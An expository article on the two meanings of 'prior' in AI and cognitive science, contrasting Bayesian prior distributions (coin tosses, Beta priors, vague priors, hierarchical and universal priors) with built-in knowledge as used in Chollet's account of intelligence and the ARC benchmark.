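# Priors in AI and cognitive science: built-in knowledge and Bayesian prior distributions

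## The two meanings of "prior"

The word "prior" has two main meanings in AI and cognitive science. In statistics, a prior, or prior distribution, is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a question before a given set of data is considered. In much of AI and developmental psychology, a prior is any knowledge or structure that a learner has before it starts a task. "Built-in knowledge" is a plainer name for this broader sense.

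*LLM-Prior* (2025), a paper on getting language models to turn verbal descriptions of a belief into a distribution, uses "prior" in the Bayesian sense: "The prior is a Beta(5.00, 5.00), centered at 0.5." François Chollet uses the word for built-in knowledge in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he asks for "a clear understanding of *human cognitive priors*" so that a test can compare people with machines fairly. A Beta(5, 5) has an equation that anyone can plot. Chollet's human priors include knowledge about objects, and he can discuss them without assuming that anyone has an equation for them.

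Textbooks do little to distinguish the two meanings. Eduardo (2026), in *From Data to Wisdom*, searched twelve reference books on Bayesian statistics, machine learning and decision making. The books define the prior distribution mathematically, but only one, James Berger's 1985 book, defines "prior information". None defines "prior knowledge", although all twelve use the phrase.

### Bayes' rule and a coin

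Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses, and a learner wants to estimate the chance of heads on the next toss. A hypothesis is one candidate answer, here a number θ for the coin's fixed chance of landing heads. The hypothesis space is the set of answers the learner can represent or consider, here every number from 0 to 1. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the observed data. If the tosses are independent, θ = 0.8 gives a particular run of eight heads and two tails a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. A fair coin gives the same run a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The data therefore support 0.8 over 0.5 by nearly seven to one.

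That ratio does not yet tell anyone what to believe, because it leaves out how plausible each value was to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

Here p(θ) is the prior distribution and p(data | θ) is the likelihood. The left side is the posterior, the distribution over hypotheses given the data. The divisor p(data) is the likelihood averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

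For coins, statisticians usually take the prior from the Beta family. The curve Beta(a, b) is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Multiplying it by the likelihood of 8 heads and 2 tails, θ⁸(1−θ)², just adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + 8, b + 2). Its mean, which is also the learner's probability of heads on the next toss, is

(a + heads) / (a + b + tosses).

In this formula, a and b work like heads and tails that the learner has counted in advance. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning that every value of θ is equally likely, and gives 9/12 = 0.75. Beta(50, 50) puts nearly all its probability close to one half and gives 58/110 = 0.53. The Beta(5, 5) of *LLM-Prior* gives 13/20 = 0.65. (The paper reports the peak of the posterior curve, 0.667, rather than its mean.) The data and the likelihood are the same in all three cases, so the estimates differ only because of the prior distribution.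 More data shrink the difference. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the flat prior gives 0.80 and Beta(50, 50) gives 0.77.

A distribution is a prior only relative to some data. Beta(9, 3) is the flat learner's posterior after ten tosses and its prior for the eleventh. Nothing in Bayes' theorem itself marks one term as the prior. Asai (2022), in *Dr. Neurosymbolic*, a guide to statistics for researchers from logic-based AI, points out that the theorem holds for any two uncertain quantities, and that people call a term "the prior" because of what it stands for in an application. Asai, who is stricter than Eduardo about what counts as a definition, finds no formal one in the popular textbooks. When Asai asked colleagues for a definition to cite, one replied that "it is a widely accepted concept".

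### Knowledge that is not in the prior distribution

Suppose the learner with the flat Beta(1, 1) prior sees another coin land HHHHHTTTTT. Most people would suspect that something changed halfway. The learner counts five heads and five tails and predicts heads with probability 6/12, or 0.5.

A different prior over θ would not help. If the tosses are independent with a fixed chance θ, each of the 252 sequences of five heads and five tails has the likelihood θ⁵(1−θ)⁵, regardless of order. Any given prior over θ therefore yields the same posterior for all 252. The switch goes undetected because of the likelihood and the hypothesis space, which contains only fixed chances.

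A second learner assumes that each toss repeats the previous one with some fixed chance s, and has a flat prior over s. Eight of the sequence's nine transitions are repeats, so the same formula gives a probability of (1 + 8)/(2 + 9) = 0.82 for another repeat. This learner therefore expects tails and gives heads a probability of only 0.18. Both learners have the prior Beta(1, 1) over a single number between 0 and 1, but they disagree because that number means something different in each learner's model.

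The same thing happens with less tidy data. In *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking*, Nalborczyk models whether participants in a psychology study turn up for 90 appointments. With a Beta(2, 2) prior and 55 attendances, the estimated chance of attendance is 57/94, or 0.606. That is a reasonable average, but the record switches between presence and absence only 28 times. Nalborczyk then generated 10,000 artificial records from the fitted model. They averaged about 42 switches, and only 71 of them had 28 or fewer. Attendance seemed to vary with the time of day, which a model with one fixed chance cannot represent. Nalborczyk had to step outside the model to find this fault, because further updating of the estimate would not have revealed it.

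An obvious reply is to enlarge the hypothesis space. A learner can consider both models of the coin, independent tosses and sticky tosses, and give each a prior probability of one half. The sequence HHHHHTTTTT has probability 1/2,772 under the independent model and 1/180 under the sticky one (if the first toss is even), a ratio of about fifteen to one. The sticky model's posterior probability is then 0.94, and the learner's probability for heads on the next toss falls to 0.20. The assumption that was fixed before now has a weight in a prior distribution, so data can shift it. But the larger space still leaves out some hypotheses, such as one in which the coin changes once, at the sixth toss, and then stays changed.

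Built-in knowledge can therefore be in at least four places: the hypothesis space, the prior weights over that space, the likelihood, and the learner's search procedure. New data affect each of these differently.

Leaving a hypothesis out of the hypothesis space has the same effect as giving it a prior weight of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no data can make an excluded hypothesis probable, while one with a small prior weight can recover given enough data in its favour. Exclusion is therefore the extreme case of a low prior weight. *Statistical Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath, 2025) describes the prior distribution as "a soft constraint" that keeps estimates from becoming extreme when data are sparse, and treats a simpler model as the limiting case, in which some parameters must be exactly zero.

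The likelihood encodes a different kind of knowledge, about how data would arise if a hypothesis were true. Gelman and colleagues count the choice of a straight line, an S-shaped curve or a neural network's structure as prior information, although none of these is a prior distribution. They add that non-Bayesian statisticians, who use no prior distribution, also rely on prior knowledge when they choose a sample size or decide which variables to include. Eduardo found that individual textbooks also locate prior knowledge in more than the prior distribution. Christopher Bishop, for instance, writes in one part of his textbook that the prior distribution can express prior knowledge and in another that the structure of a model can capture it.

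A learning procedure can have the same effect as a prior distribution on some data but not on other data, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a program starts from a guess of 0.5, moves a tenth of the way towards the observed frequency of heads, and stops. On 8 heads in 10 it answers 0.53, which matches the answer from the Beta(50, 50) prior to two decimals. Nobody gave the program a distribution, but its starting point and stopping rule kept its answer near 0.5. On 800 heads in 1,000, the program still answers 0.53, while the Beta(50, 50) learner answers 0.77.

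Statisticians normally distinguish starting values from priors. Gelman and colleagues describe starting values as the numbers from which a computation begins. They say a good computation should not depend on these numbers, but warn that in practice it sometimes does. Other fields deliberately put knowledge in starting values. One of the textbooks in Eduardo's review advises building prior knowledge into a planning program by setting the initial counts and values it keeps for each possible action.

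How one would check prior knowledge depends on how it enters the model. Eduardo's example is the claim that a model "incorporates prior knowledge from experts". This might mean that the experts drew a probability curve, fixed the model's structure, or advised on what to measure. A critic who doubts the curve can try another and see whether the answer changes, but checking the structure requires building another model.

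### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

Computer scientists use the general term "inductive bias" for what all four places can hold. The standard definition comes from Tom Mitchell's 1980 report on the need for biases in learning generalisations. It defines a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than agreement with the examples, as quoted in Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey. Bias in this sense is not a fault, and it is unrelated to bias in statistics, which is a systematic error in an estimate.

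*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains why learning needs a bias, as Mitchell's title says it does. A set of examples is always finite, and infinitely many general rules agree with it. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 go with the outputs 2, 4 and 6. For the input 10, linear regression, which assumes a straight line, predicts 20, while a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the output of the closest known example, predicts 6. Both methods fit the three examples perfectly and differ only in their inductive biases, so the examples cannot show which bias is right.

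Wolpert (1996) proved a related result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. It states that all learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases outside their training data, when one averages uniformly over all possible problems and measures error in a standard way, such as by counting mistakes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories. An algorithm is a rule that fixes a guess for each of the seven possible records of previous days (one of no days, two of one day and four of two days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake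 in three, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one. The average error is therefore one half for every algorithm, including the rule that always predicts the opposite of yesterday.

This result depends on the uniform average. Weighting the eight histories equally assumes that each breakfast is an independent fair coin toss, so past breakfasts give no information about the next one. The flat prior in the coin example, Beta(1, 1), is instead flat over the coin's chance of heads. It gives the sequence HHH a probability of 1/4 and HHT a probability of 1/12, so after two heads it predicts a third with probability 3/4. A prior that is flat over sequences gives each of them a probability of 1/8 and always predicts heads with probability 1/2, whatever came before. Calling a prior "flat" or "uninformative" therefore means little without specifying what it is flat over. Sterkenburg and Grünwald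 trace the observation that some uniform distributions rule out learning back to George Boole in 1854.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert treats the uniform distribution over problems as a tool, not a description of the world. He argues that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another must justify that preference. His example is cross-validation, which chooses the method that did best on data not used to train it. Without some assumption about which problems occur, he argues, there is no formal ground for preferring it to anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method that did worst. Saying that the real distribution of problems is non-uniform is not enough, because it could be non-uniform in a way that favours the wrong method.

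Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this burden. They reply that nobody has justified the uniform distribution either, or explained what it would mean for learning problems to occur with fixed probabilities. They keep a weaker result that requires no averaging. For any algorithm whose only input is data, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. This result is enough to support Mitchell. They add that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies, and that the bias comes from the model. Bayes' rule fits this description well, since it gives no conclusion about a coin until someone specifies a hypothesis space, a likelihood and a prior.

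The theorem does not imply that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed bias, though researchers have often concluded that it does. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that a uniform average is almost entirely an average over patternless data. They measure pattern by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Among all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real data sets, from labelled images to tables of flight delays, compress far more than that. A single bias towards simple patterns can therefore work for many problems. When the team turned tables of data into images, networks designed for vision still learned from them. The experiments do not refute Wolpert, who would say that they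 assume a particular distribution of problems, but they make that assumption look reasonable for data that people actually encounter.

### Innate, and prior to a task

The broad sense of "prior" can also be confused with "innate". Something is innate if it comes from evolution and development rather than learning, though it may mature after birth. The word "innate" properly applies only to animals and people. Knowledge is prior to a task if the learner has it when the task begins, even if the learner acquired it the day before.

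In statistics, a prior often comes from experience. An adult who picks up a coin expects it to be roughly fair. That expectation precedes the ten tosses and could reasonably be written as a Beta(50, 50), but the adult got it from a lifetime of coins and from being told. Nalborczyk's Beta(2, 2) came from earlier experiments. Berger, in the definition that Eduardo quotes, says that prior information generally comes from "past experience about similar situations". Chollet, however, treats priors and experience as separate things that a fair test must control for, and the human priors he wants to build into the test are innate.

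The word "innate" has no clear use for machines. Everything a program has at the start of a task came from its designers or from earlier data, and both count as prior to the task. Similarly, a person's knowledge of their first language is prior to a reading test, regardless of how much of it they had to learn.

### Three positions

Researchers relate the two meanings in three ways. Some hold that a prior is only a probability distribution. Statisticians took this view when, by Asai's account, they objected to a paper's "trainable prior" because a prior should be fixed. Others, including Chollet, use "prior" for whatever a system knows at the start, whether or not it is expressed mathematically. Still others hold that every inductive bias amounts to a prior distribution, even if nobody has written the distribution down. Wolpert uses the word this way when he attributes scientists' trust in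 tests on fresh data to an "implicit prior" that is "quite difficult to express mathematically".

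## The view that a prior is a probability distribution and nothing else

The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines for sale in the United States, defines a prior as "the pre-study probability distribution for model parameters" in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A parameter is an unknown number in a model, such as the size of a drug's effect. Under this definition, a company that knows a great deal about its drug does not have a prior until it has given a probability to every range of effects the drug might have.

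The strict definition has much in its favour. Someone who says that a drug probably works has not said whether a small benefit is more likely than a large one, or how likely harm is. A distribution over the drug's possible effects specifies all of this. Its probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of one effect means lowering the probability of others.

Together with a likelihood, a prior distribution also determines in advance how far each result should move the estimate. Suppose the prior for an effect is a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, and a study estimates the effect with a standard error of e. Under the usual normal likelihood, Bayes' rule puts the new best estimate at a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the way from zero to the study's estimate. If s and e are equal, the estimate moves halfway. If e is three times s, it moves a tenth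 of the way.

Finally, people can check a prior distribution by simulating data from it. They draw parameter values from the prior, generate artificial data from each draw, and ask whether the data look possible. In *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) did this for a model that predicts fine-particle air pollution around the world from satellite readings calibrated with 2,980 ground monitors. They first used very wide priors, of the kind that some statisticians recommend as "vague", and the simulated pollution levels were "completely impossible". They then centred the priors on the assumption that the satellite is roughly right, and the simulations became much more plausible. Even these priors sometimes produced more than 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, which is very high, but Gabry and colleagues want a prior to leave some room for extremes.

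The method suits experts who know their subject better than they know statistics. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends it because researchers often find simulated data much easier to judge than a distribution over the parameters of a complex model. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) concludes more generally that the prior "is connected to the data, and so is potentially testable". A verbal claim about what a learner knows cannot be tested this way until someone turns it into predictions.

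### What the probabilities stand for

Statisticians who agree that a prior is a distribution still disagree about what its probabilities mean. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage treat them as one person's degrees of belief, which that person could back with bets. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.2 should be willing to pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. According to Sterkenburg's (2026) summary of this tradition in *Solomonoff Induction*, a rational person's beliefs must fit together as probabilities and change by Bayes' rule, but rationality does not determine which probabilities the person starts with.

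The physicist Edwin Jaynes found this far too permissive. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) argued that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same prior, and that personal probability "belongs to the field of psychology". His main tool was the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution that agrees with the known facts. Suppose we know only that a die's rolls average 4.5, where a fair die's would average 3.5. Everyone who applies the principle to that fact gets the same probabilities, which rise from 5% for a one to 35% for a six, with each number about 1.45 times as likely as the one before it.

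The principle does not give a single prior when the unknown quantity is continuous, because the answer depends on how the quantity is expressed. A prior that is flat over a runner's speed is not flat over the time the runner takes. Harold Jeffreys had devised a rule that avoids this by calculating the prior from the likelihood, so that a change of scale makes no difference. For an unknown chance, his rule gives Beta(½, ½), which puts 41% of its probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% for a flat prior. Jaynes dealt with the same difficulty by using symmetries of the problem. Neither approach can use every kind of knowledge. Jaynes gave the example of learning that "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion" that some quantity might exceed 100. If Jones is a shrewd judge, this is relevant, but Jaynes knew of no way to turn it into a distribution.

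A prior may also summarise past frequencies. According to Jaynes, most statisticians of his time accepted prior probabilities only when they came from frequency data. Drug trials now use priors based on earlier results, and the FDA gives examples. One is the main phase 3 trial of REBYOTA, a treatment made from gut microbes that prevents a bowel infection from returning. The trial used a Bayesian model that incorporated data from an earlier phase 2 trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. In other cases, companies have used results from adults to help estimate a diabetes drug's effect in children, after reviewers judged the disease similar enough in both groups.

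A prior often represents neither anyone's belief nor recorded data. *Bayesian Inference* (2010) acknowledges that analysts often choose one on "practical or computational grounds". Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, describe priors used to stabilise estimates. They compare two results from 75 trials. If 40 succeed, almost any reasonable prior will do. If all 75 succeed, the likelihood is highest at a success rate of exactly 1, which would mean that failure is impossible. A mild Beta(2, 2) prior lowers the estimate to 77/79, or about 0.975. An analyst can use this prior to stabilise the estimate without believing that it describes the world.

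None of these interpretations requires a prior to be innate. The posterior from the phase 3 REBYOTA trial could in turn be the prior for another trial.

### Zero stays zero

A prior probability of zero rules a hypothesis out no matter how much evidence follows, just as leaving it out of the hypothesis space does. A tiny prior probability can be overcome by enough evidence. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a million, and each new observation is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Twenty observations multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes them roughly even. Ten more bring them to about a thousand to one in favour.

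A prior of zero can be useful. Jaynes imagines a quantity that cannot exceed 6, and a conventional analysis that estimates it at 8, with an interval from 7 to 9. A prior that is zero above 6 rules out these impossible values. But if a zero is mistaken, the learner can never discover the mistake by updating. And if every hypothesis with a positive prior gives the observed data a probability of zero, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so there is no posterior.

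For a continuous quantity, a smooth prior gives every exact value a probability of zero, yet the posterior can still concentrate around any value inside the range that the prior covers. With such a prior, the learner can never conclude that the value is *exactly* some number, for example that a drug has precisely no effect. That conclusion is possible only if the prior gives the number itself a probability above zero.

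### How a vague prior can be a strong one

Researchers who want their conclusions to depend mainly on the data often choose a very wide prior, which can mislead them. Many models describe a chance θ by its log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), because log-odds can take any value while a chance must stay between 0 and 1. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, a chance of 99.3% has log-odds of 5, and a chance of 0.7% has log-odds of −5.

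A normal prior on the log-odds, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, puts about 62% of its probability on chances below 0.7% or above 99.3%. Those limits correspond to log-odds of −5 and 5, which are only half a standard deviation from the centre. Only 17% of the probability is left for chances between 10% and 90%. The prior looks noncommittal because it covers a wide range of log-odds, but widening it makes the problem worse. With a standard deviation of 100, about 96% of the probability is in the two extremes.

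Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, plot the resulting curve, which statisticians call a "bathtub" because it is low in the middle and rises steeply at both ends. They also work backwards from the prior a researcher probably wanted, one that makes every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under that prior, the log-odds follow a standard logistic distribution, which is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.8. When the log-odds are a sum of several terms, the prior on each term must be narrower because the spreads add up.

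The choice of prior can change a scientific conclusion. In *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models*, Northrup and Gerber (2018) reanalysed bird counts from 1,046 sites in Oregon with a model that estimates whether a species lives at a site, allowing for surveys that miss it. They repeated the analysis with normal priors whose variances ranged from 1 to 1,000. For the gray jay, the 95% interval for the effect of mature forest excluded zero under every prior except the widest, so a researcher who used that prior could have reported weak evidence for an effect that the other analyses supported. For the song sparrow, which observers had detected at more than twice as many sites, the prior made no visible difference. In simulations, however, adding sites reduced the prior's influence only for a fairly narrow range of prior widths.

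### Why the prior needs a likelihood

The jay and the sparrow got the same priors, which did harm in only one case. Gelman and colleagues build their 2017 argument on cases like this. Their main example is a Satoshi Kanazawa paper reporting that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more girls than the rest, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior on the true difference gives a 99.2% probability that beautiful parents are more likely to have girls, and a 50% probability that the difference exceeds 8 points.

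Yet the share of girls among births stays near 48.5% over time and across populations, and the differences researchers have found between large groups are around half a percentage point or less. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points expresses this knowledge. The fraction given earlier then puts the estimate at 0.007 points, less than a thousandth of the way from zero to the survey's result, and the probability that beautiful parents have more girls falls to about 53%. Even a prior five times as wide gives an estimate of only 0.2 points and a probability of about 64%.

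The flat prior was harmful because the data were imprecise relative to any plausible effect. With the same sample and prior, a researcher looking for real differences of 5 points or more would have had little trouble. To judge whether a prior is harmless, one therefore has to know what data it will be used with and how the model connects those data to the parameter, as well as the shape of its curve.

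Under the strict definition, a prior should contain only what people knew before seeing the data, so it ought not to depend on how someone plans to measure things. In practice, statisticians often choose it with the likelihood in mind. Gelman and colleagues resolve this conflict by pointing out that every prior is an approximation. An analyst cannot specify every detail of a distribution with equal care, and the likelihood determines which details matter.

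Some details of a prior matter however many observations there are. In certain models, observations within a fixed interval can determine a combination of two parameters but not each one separately, so the estimates of the individual parameters still depend on the prior. Other details matter only for some purposes. Widening a prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 may leave the estimate of a parameter unchanged, yet it cuts the probability of the data under the model by a factor of about ten. A researcher who compares models by that probability would count the change heavily against the model.

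Parameters also need to be examined together, not just one at a time. If each of 100 parameters has an independent normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1, values near zero are the most probable for each. But the squares of 100 such values add up to about 100, so the prior puts almost all its probability on points about 10 units from the origin in the 100-dimensional parameter space. An analyst who chose this prior believing that most of the parameters were close to zero would have given that belief almost no probability.

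Gelman and colleagues conclude that every prior is a probability distribution, but that a distribution becomes a prior only when someone pairs it with a likelihood. A distribution between −4 and −1 could never be a prior for a standard deviation, which cannot be negative. They also would not call a distribution a prior if it generates absurd data, though it seems more natural to call it a bad prior. Either way, the view that a prior is a distribution "and nothing else" needs amending. The prior contains nothing beyond the distribution, but predicting observations from it also requires a likelihood.

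### Learning a prior from experience

A learner can acquire a prior from data if it uses a hierarchical model, which places a prior on the settings of another prior. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. Most people would expect the rest of that bag to be black, although a single marble would normally be weak evidence about the others.

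In the model, each bag has its own share of black marbles, and those shares follow a Beta distribution with two settings. One, b, is the average share of black across all the bags. The other, α, describes how mixed the bags are. If α is small, nearly every bag is all one colour. If α is large, every bag resembles the average. After one black marble from a new bag, the expected share of black in that bag is

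(1 + αb) / (1 + α).

A conventional model fixes the settings in advance, say at α = 1 and b = 0.5. The formula then gives 0.75 however many other bags the learner has seen. The hierarchical model instead starts with a broad distribution over α, with a mean of 1, and a flat one over b. Kemp and colleagues gave it 20 marbles from each of ten all-black bags and ten all-white bags. The model inferred that α is small, and its expected share of black in the new bag rose to 0.99, which an α of about 0.02 would give.

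The same model learns when *not* to generalise. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. People concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Kemp and colleagues reproduced this pattern by giving their model data on 20 tribes, each with a uniform skin colour and an obesity rate between 10% and 40%. Such experience would therefore be enough to produce the judgements, but the modellers chose the 20 tribes themselves, so the match does not show that people acquired the judgements this way.

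The model also predicts that the best way to use 64 marbles to teach a learner that bags are uniform is to draw two from each of 32 bags. Drawing one from each of 64 bags teaches nothing about uniformity, because the learner never sees two marbles from the same bag. With many bags and few marbles from each, the learner can become confident about bags in general while still unsure about any particular bag. Kemp and colleagues suggest that some of children's abstract knowledge may look innate only because children acquire it before the details.

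The model follows Bayes' rule throughout. The learner's expectations about a new bag change, but the distribution over α and b that it held before the first bag stays fixed. One could describe the whole model as a single, very complicated prior over all the bags at once. Someone still has to supply the top level, and Kemp and colleagues say that their models do not produce such knowledge "out of thin air". They hope to add levels until the assumptions at the top are simple enough that nobody objects to them.

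### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 what looks like the ideal top level, a prior that would suit any prediction problem. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run every possible program, and feed it random bits. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with that sequence. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, and a particular 20-bit program with probability of about one in a million. A sequence like 010101…, which a short program can print, therefore gets far more probability than a patternless sequence of the same length. (Some programs stall and print nothing further, so the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than one. Strictly speaking, this "universal prior" is not quite a probability distribution.)

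The universal prior never mistakenly gives zero probability to a pattern that a program can generate. It also guarantees a limit on how much worse its predictions can be than a rival's. A predictor can be scored after each bit by the negative logarithm (base 2) of the probability it gave to that bit, with a lower total being better. If the universal prior gives a rival predictor a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the universal prior's total will never exceed the rival's by more than 100, however long the sequence runs.

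Sterkenburg argues that this falls short of a universal method for two reasons. The prior's predictions are not computable, and an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable method could be universal. Given any computable predictor, a program can run it and, at each step, output a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never learns its pattern.

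The other reason is that there are infinitely many universal computers, each with its own machine language, and choosing one is itself an assumption. Given a patternless string of 10,000 bits, we can build a machine that prints the string if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as an ordinary universal machine would. This machine is also universal, but it gives the string a prior probability of at least one half, while the ordinary machine gives it something closer to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

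Solomonoff's defenders can answer that any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. The shortest programs for a sequence on two given machines therefore differ in length by at most a constant, which matters less as the sequence grows. Sterkenburg replies that this constant can be arbitrarily large, so the choice of machine can make any amount of difference for a particular sequence. Real learners have only finite data, so for them an argument for one machine language over another looks much like an argument for one inductive bias over another.

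From this, Sterkenburg concludes that, in general, a Bayesian analysis "helps us to locate these restrictive assumptions, namely in the prior", but does not justify them. The claim fits Solomonoff's setting, where each hypothesis is already a complete set of probabilities for the data and there is no separate likelihood to choose. In an ordinary analysis, some of the assumptions are in the likelihood and the hypothesis space, so examining the prior distribution over parameters will not reveal them.

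### Learners that hold no distribution

The strict view is less useful for learners that do not use probabilities. A nearest-neighbour program has a definite inductive bias but no distribution over hypotheses, so a strict statistician can say that it has no prior. That answer is consistent and also practical, because it keeps people from assuming they could plot the program's prior or simulate data from it.

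This view becomes awkward when two learners behave alike. Kemp and colleagues extended their marble model to learn that solid objects with the same name tend to share a shape, while substances with the same name tend to share a material. In 2005 Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith had trained a neural network that learned the same two expectations and gave similar results on new items. A researcher can read the Bayesian model's expectations from its distributions, but the network's are spread over its connections, and Kemp and colleagues complain that it is hard to tell which assumptions account for such a network's success. On the strict view, only the Bayesian model has a prior, so the word cannot be used for the expectations the two learners share.

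Children are harder to classify. Kemp and colleagues present their model as an account of the problem a child solves, and make no claim about the mechanism in the child's head. A child could therefore behave exactly as the model predicts without holding a probability distribution. Under the strict definition, a toddler who expects things with the same name to share a shape may or may not have a prior.

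## The view that a prior is whatever a system knows at the start

On the broad definition, the toddler has a prior whether her brain stores her expectation about shapes as probabilities, as a rule or as a habit of looking. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, explains this usage to a fictional former student who has met the noun only in Bayesian statistics. In AI, he says, it means knowledge "that the agent, an AI system or a human, brings to the table".

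François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gives the fullest account of this meaning in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He wants a fair test of intelligence to control for prior knowledge because a system can be skilled without being good at learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using chess knowledge that engineers had put into it. People have to learn chess, so playing it well is good evidence of a person's ability to learn but poor evidence of a program's. Large amounts of data can also produce skill in a system that learns poorly. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and copy the move from the stored situation most like the present one. It would start with almost no knowledge and could become very good at that game, but it would need millions more examples to play a different one. Chollet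 therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

### Three kinds of human prior

Chollet divides the priors people are born with into three kinds. Sensorimotor priors are reflexes, such as a baby's grasp and the eye movements that keep its gaze steady when its head turns. Meta-learning priors govern how people learn, and may include assumptions about causes or about the world consisting of parts within parts. Knowledge priors concern the world around us, including objects, places, small numbers and other people's goals.

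He argues that only knowledge priors need controlling for. Reflexes matter only to someone who wants to build an artificial human body. Meta-learning priors are what a test of intelligence should measure, so correcting for them would defeat its purpose. But a system that lacks prior knowledge starts at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it learns.

Chollet concedes in a footnote that the line between knowledge and ways of learning is hard to draw. His example is the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions, which one could call either knowledge about space or a specialised ability to learn routes. A fair test must correct for this machinery if it is knowledge, but should reward it if it is a way of learning.

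Chollet based his list of knowledge priors on core knowledge, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory that infants start with a few specialised systems for representing the world. He took four systems from a 2007 paper by Spelke and Katherine Kinzler and built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) on them. Each ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid.

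| Core knowledge system | What people assume or can do | Use in ARC puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other only by contact | Seeing touching cells as one shape, even when another shape partly hides it |
| Agents | Some objects have goals and pursue them efficiently | Seeing a line as trying to reach a target (helpful, but perhaps never essential) |
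| Number | People can compare, add and subtract small quantities | Counting or sorting shapes, with quantities up to about ten |
| Space | People register distance, direction, inside and outside | Symmetry, rotation, containment |

Chollet expected the list of innate knowledge to be short because natural selection encodes information about the environment in genes very slowly, and only about conditions that stay the same for a long time. Most of what people are born knowing should therefore be ancient and shared with other primates.

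The list is unsettled. Spelke and Kinzler considered a fifth system, for social partners. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on solving ARC puzzles, reports that later work has expanded the theory to six systems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, lists basic physics separately in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and leaves out number.

It is also unclear whether all of this knowledge is innate. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say that children acquire it "very early (typically before age four)". Three months later, *ARC-AGI-3* again presented the benchmark as a test of "innate reasoning rather than acquired knowledge". The difference matters to Chollet's original scheme, which treats priors and experience as separate quantities, because whatever a child learns at three is experience. It hardly matters for a test of adults, who all have the knowledge either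 way.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet also proposed a way to put a number on prior knowledge. He used algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. H(x) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed universal computer. H(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can read y for free. Let Sol be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and let IS be the "intelligent system" before it trains on the task. The system's priors for that task are then

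P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol|IS)) / H(Sol).

Suppose a program needs 1,000 bits to print the solution from scratch, but only 300 bits if it can read the initial system. Then P = (1,000 − 300)/1,000 = 0.7, so the system already contains 70% of the information in the solution. (Chollet describes P in words as the fraction still missing, which would be 0.3, but his formula and his reading of P as closeness to a solution both give 0.7.) P is 0 if the system contains nothing relevant, and close to 1 if it contains the whole solution.

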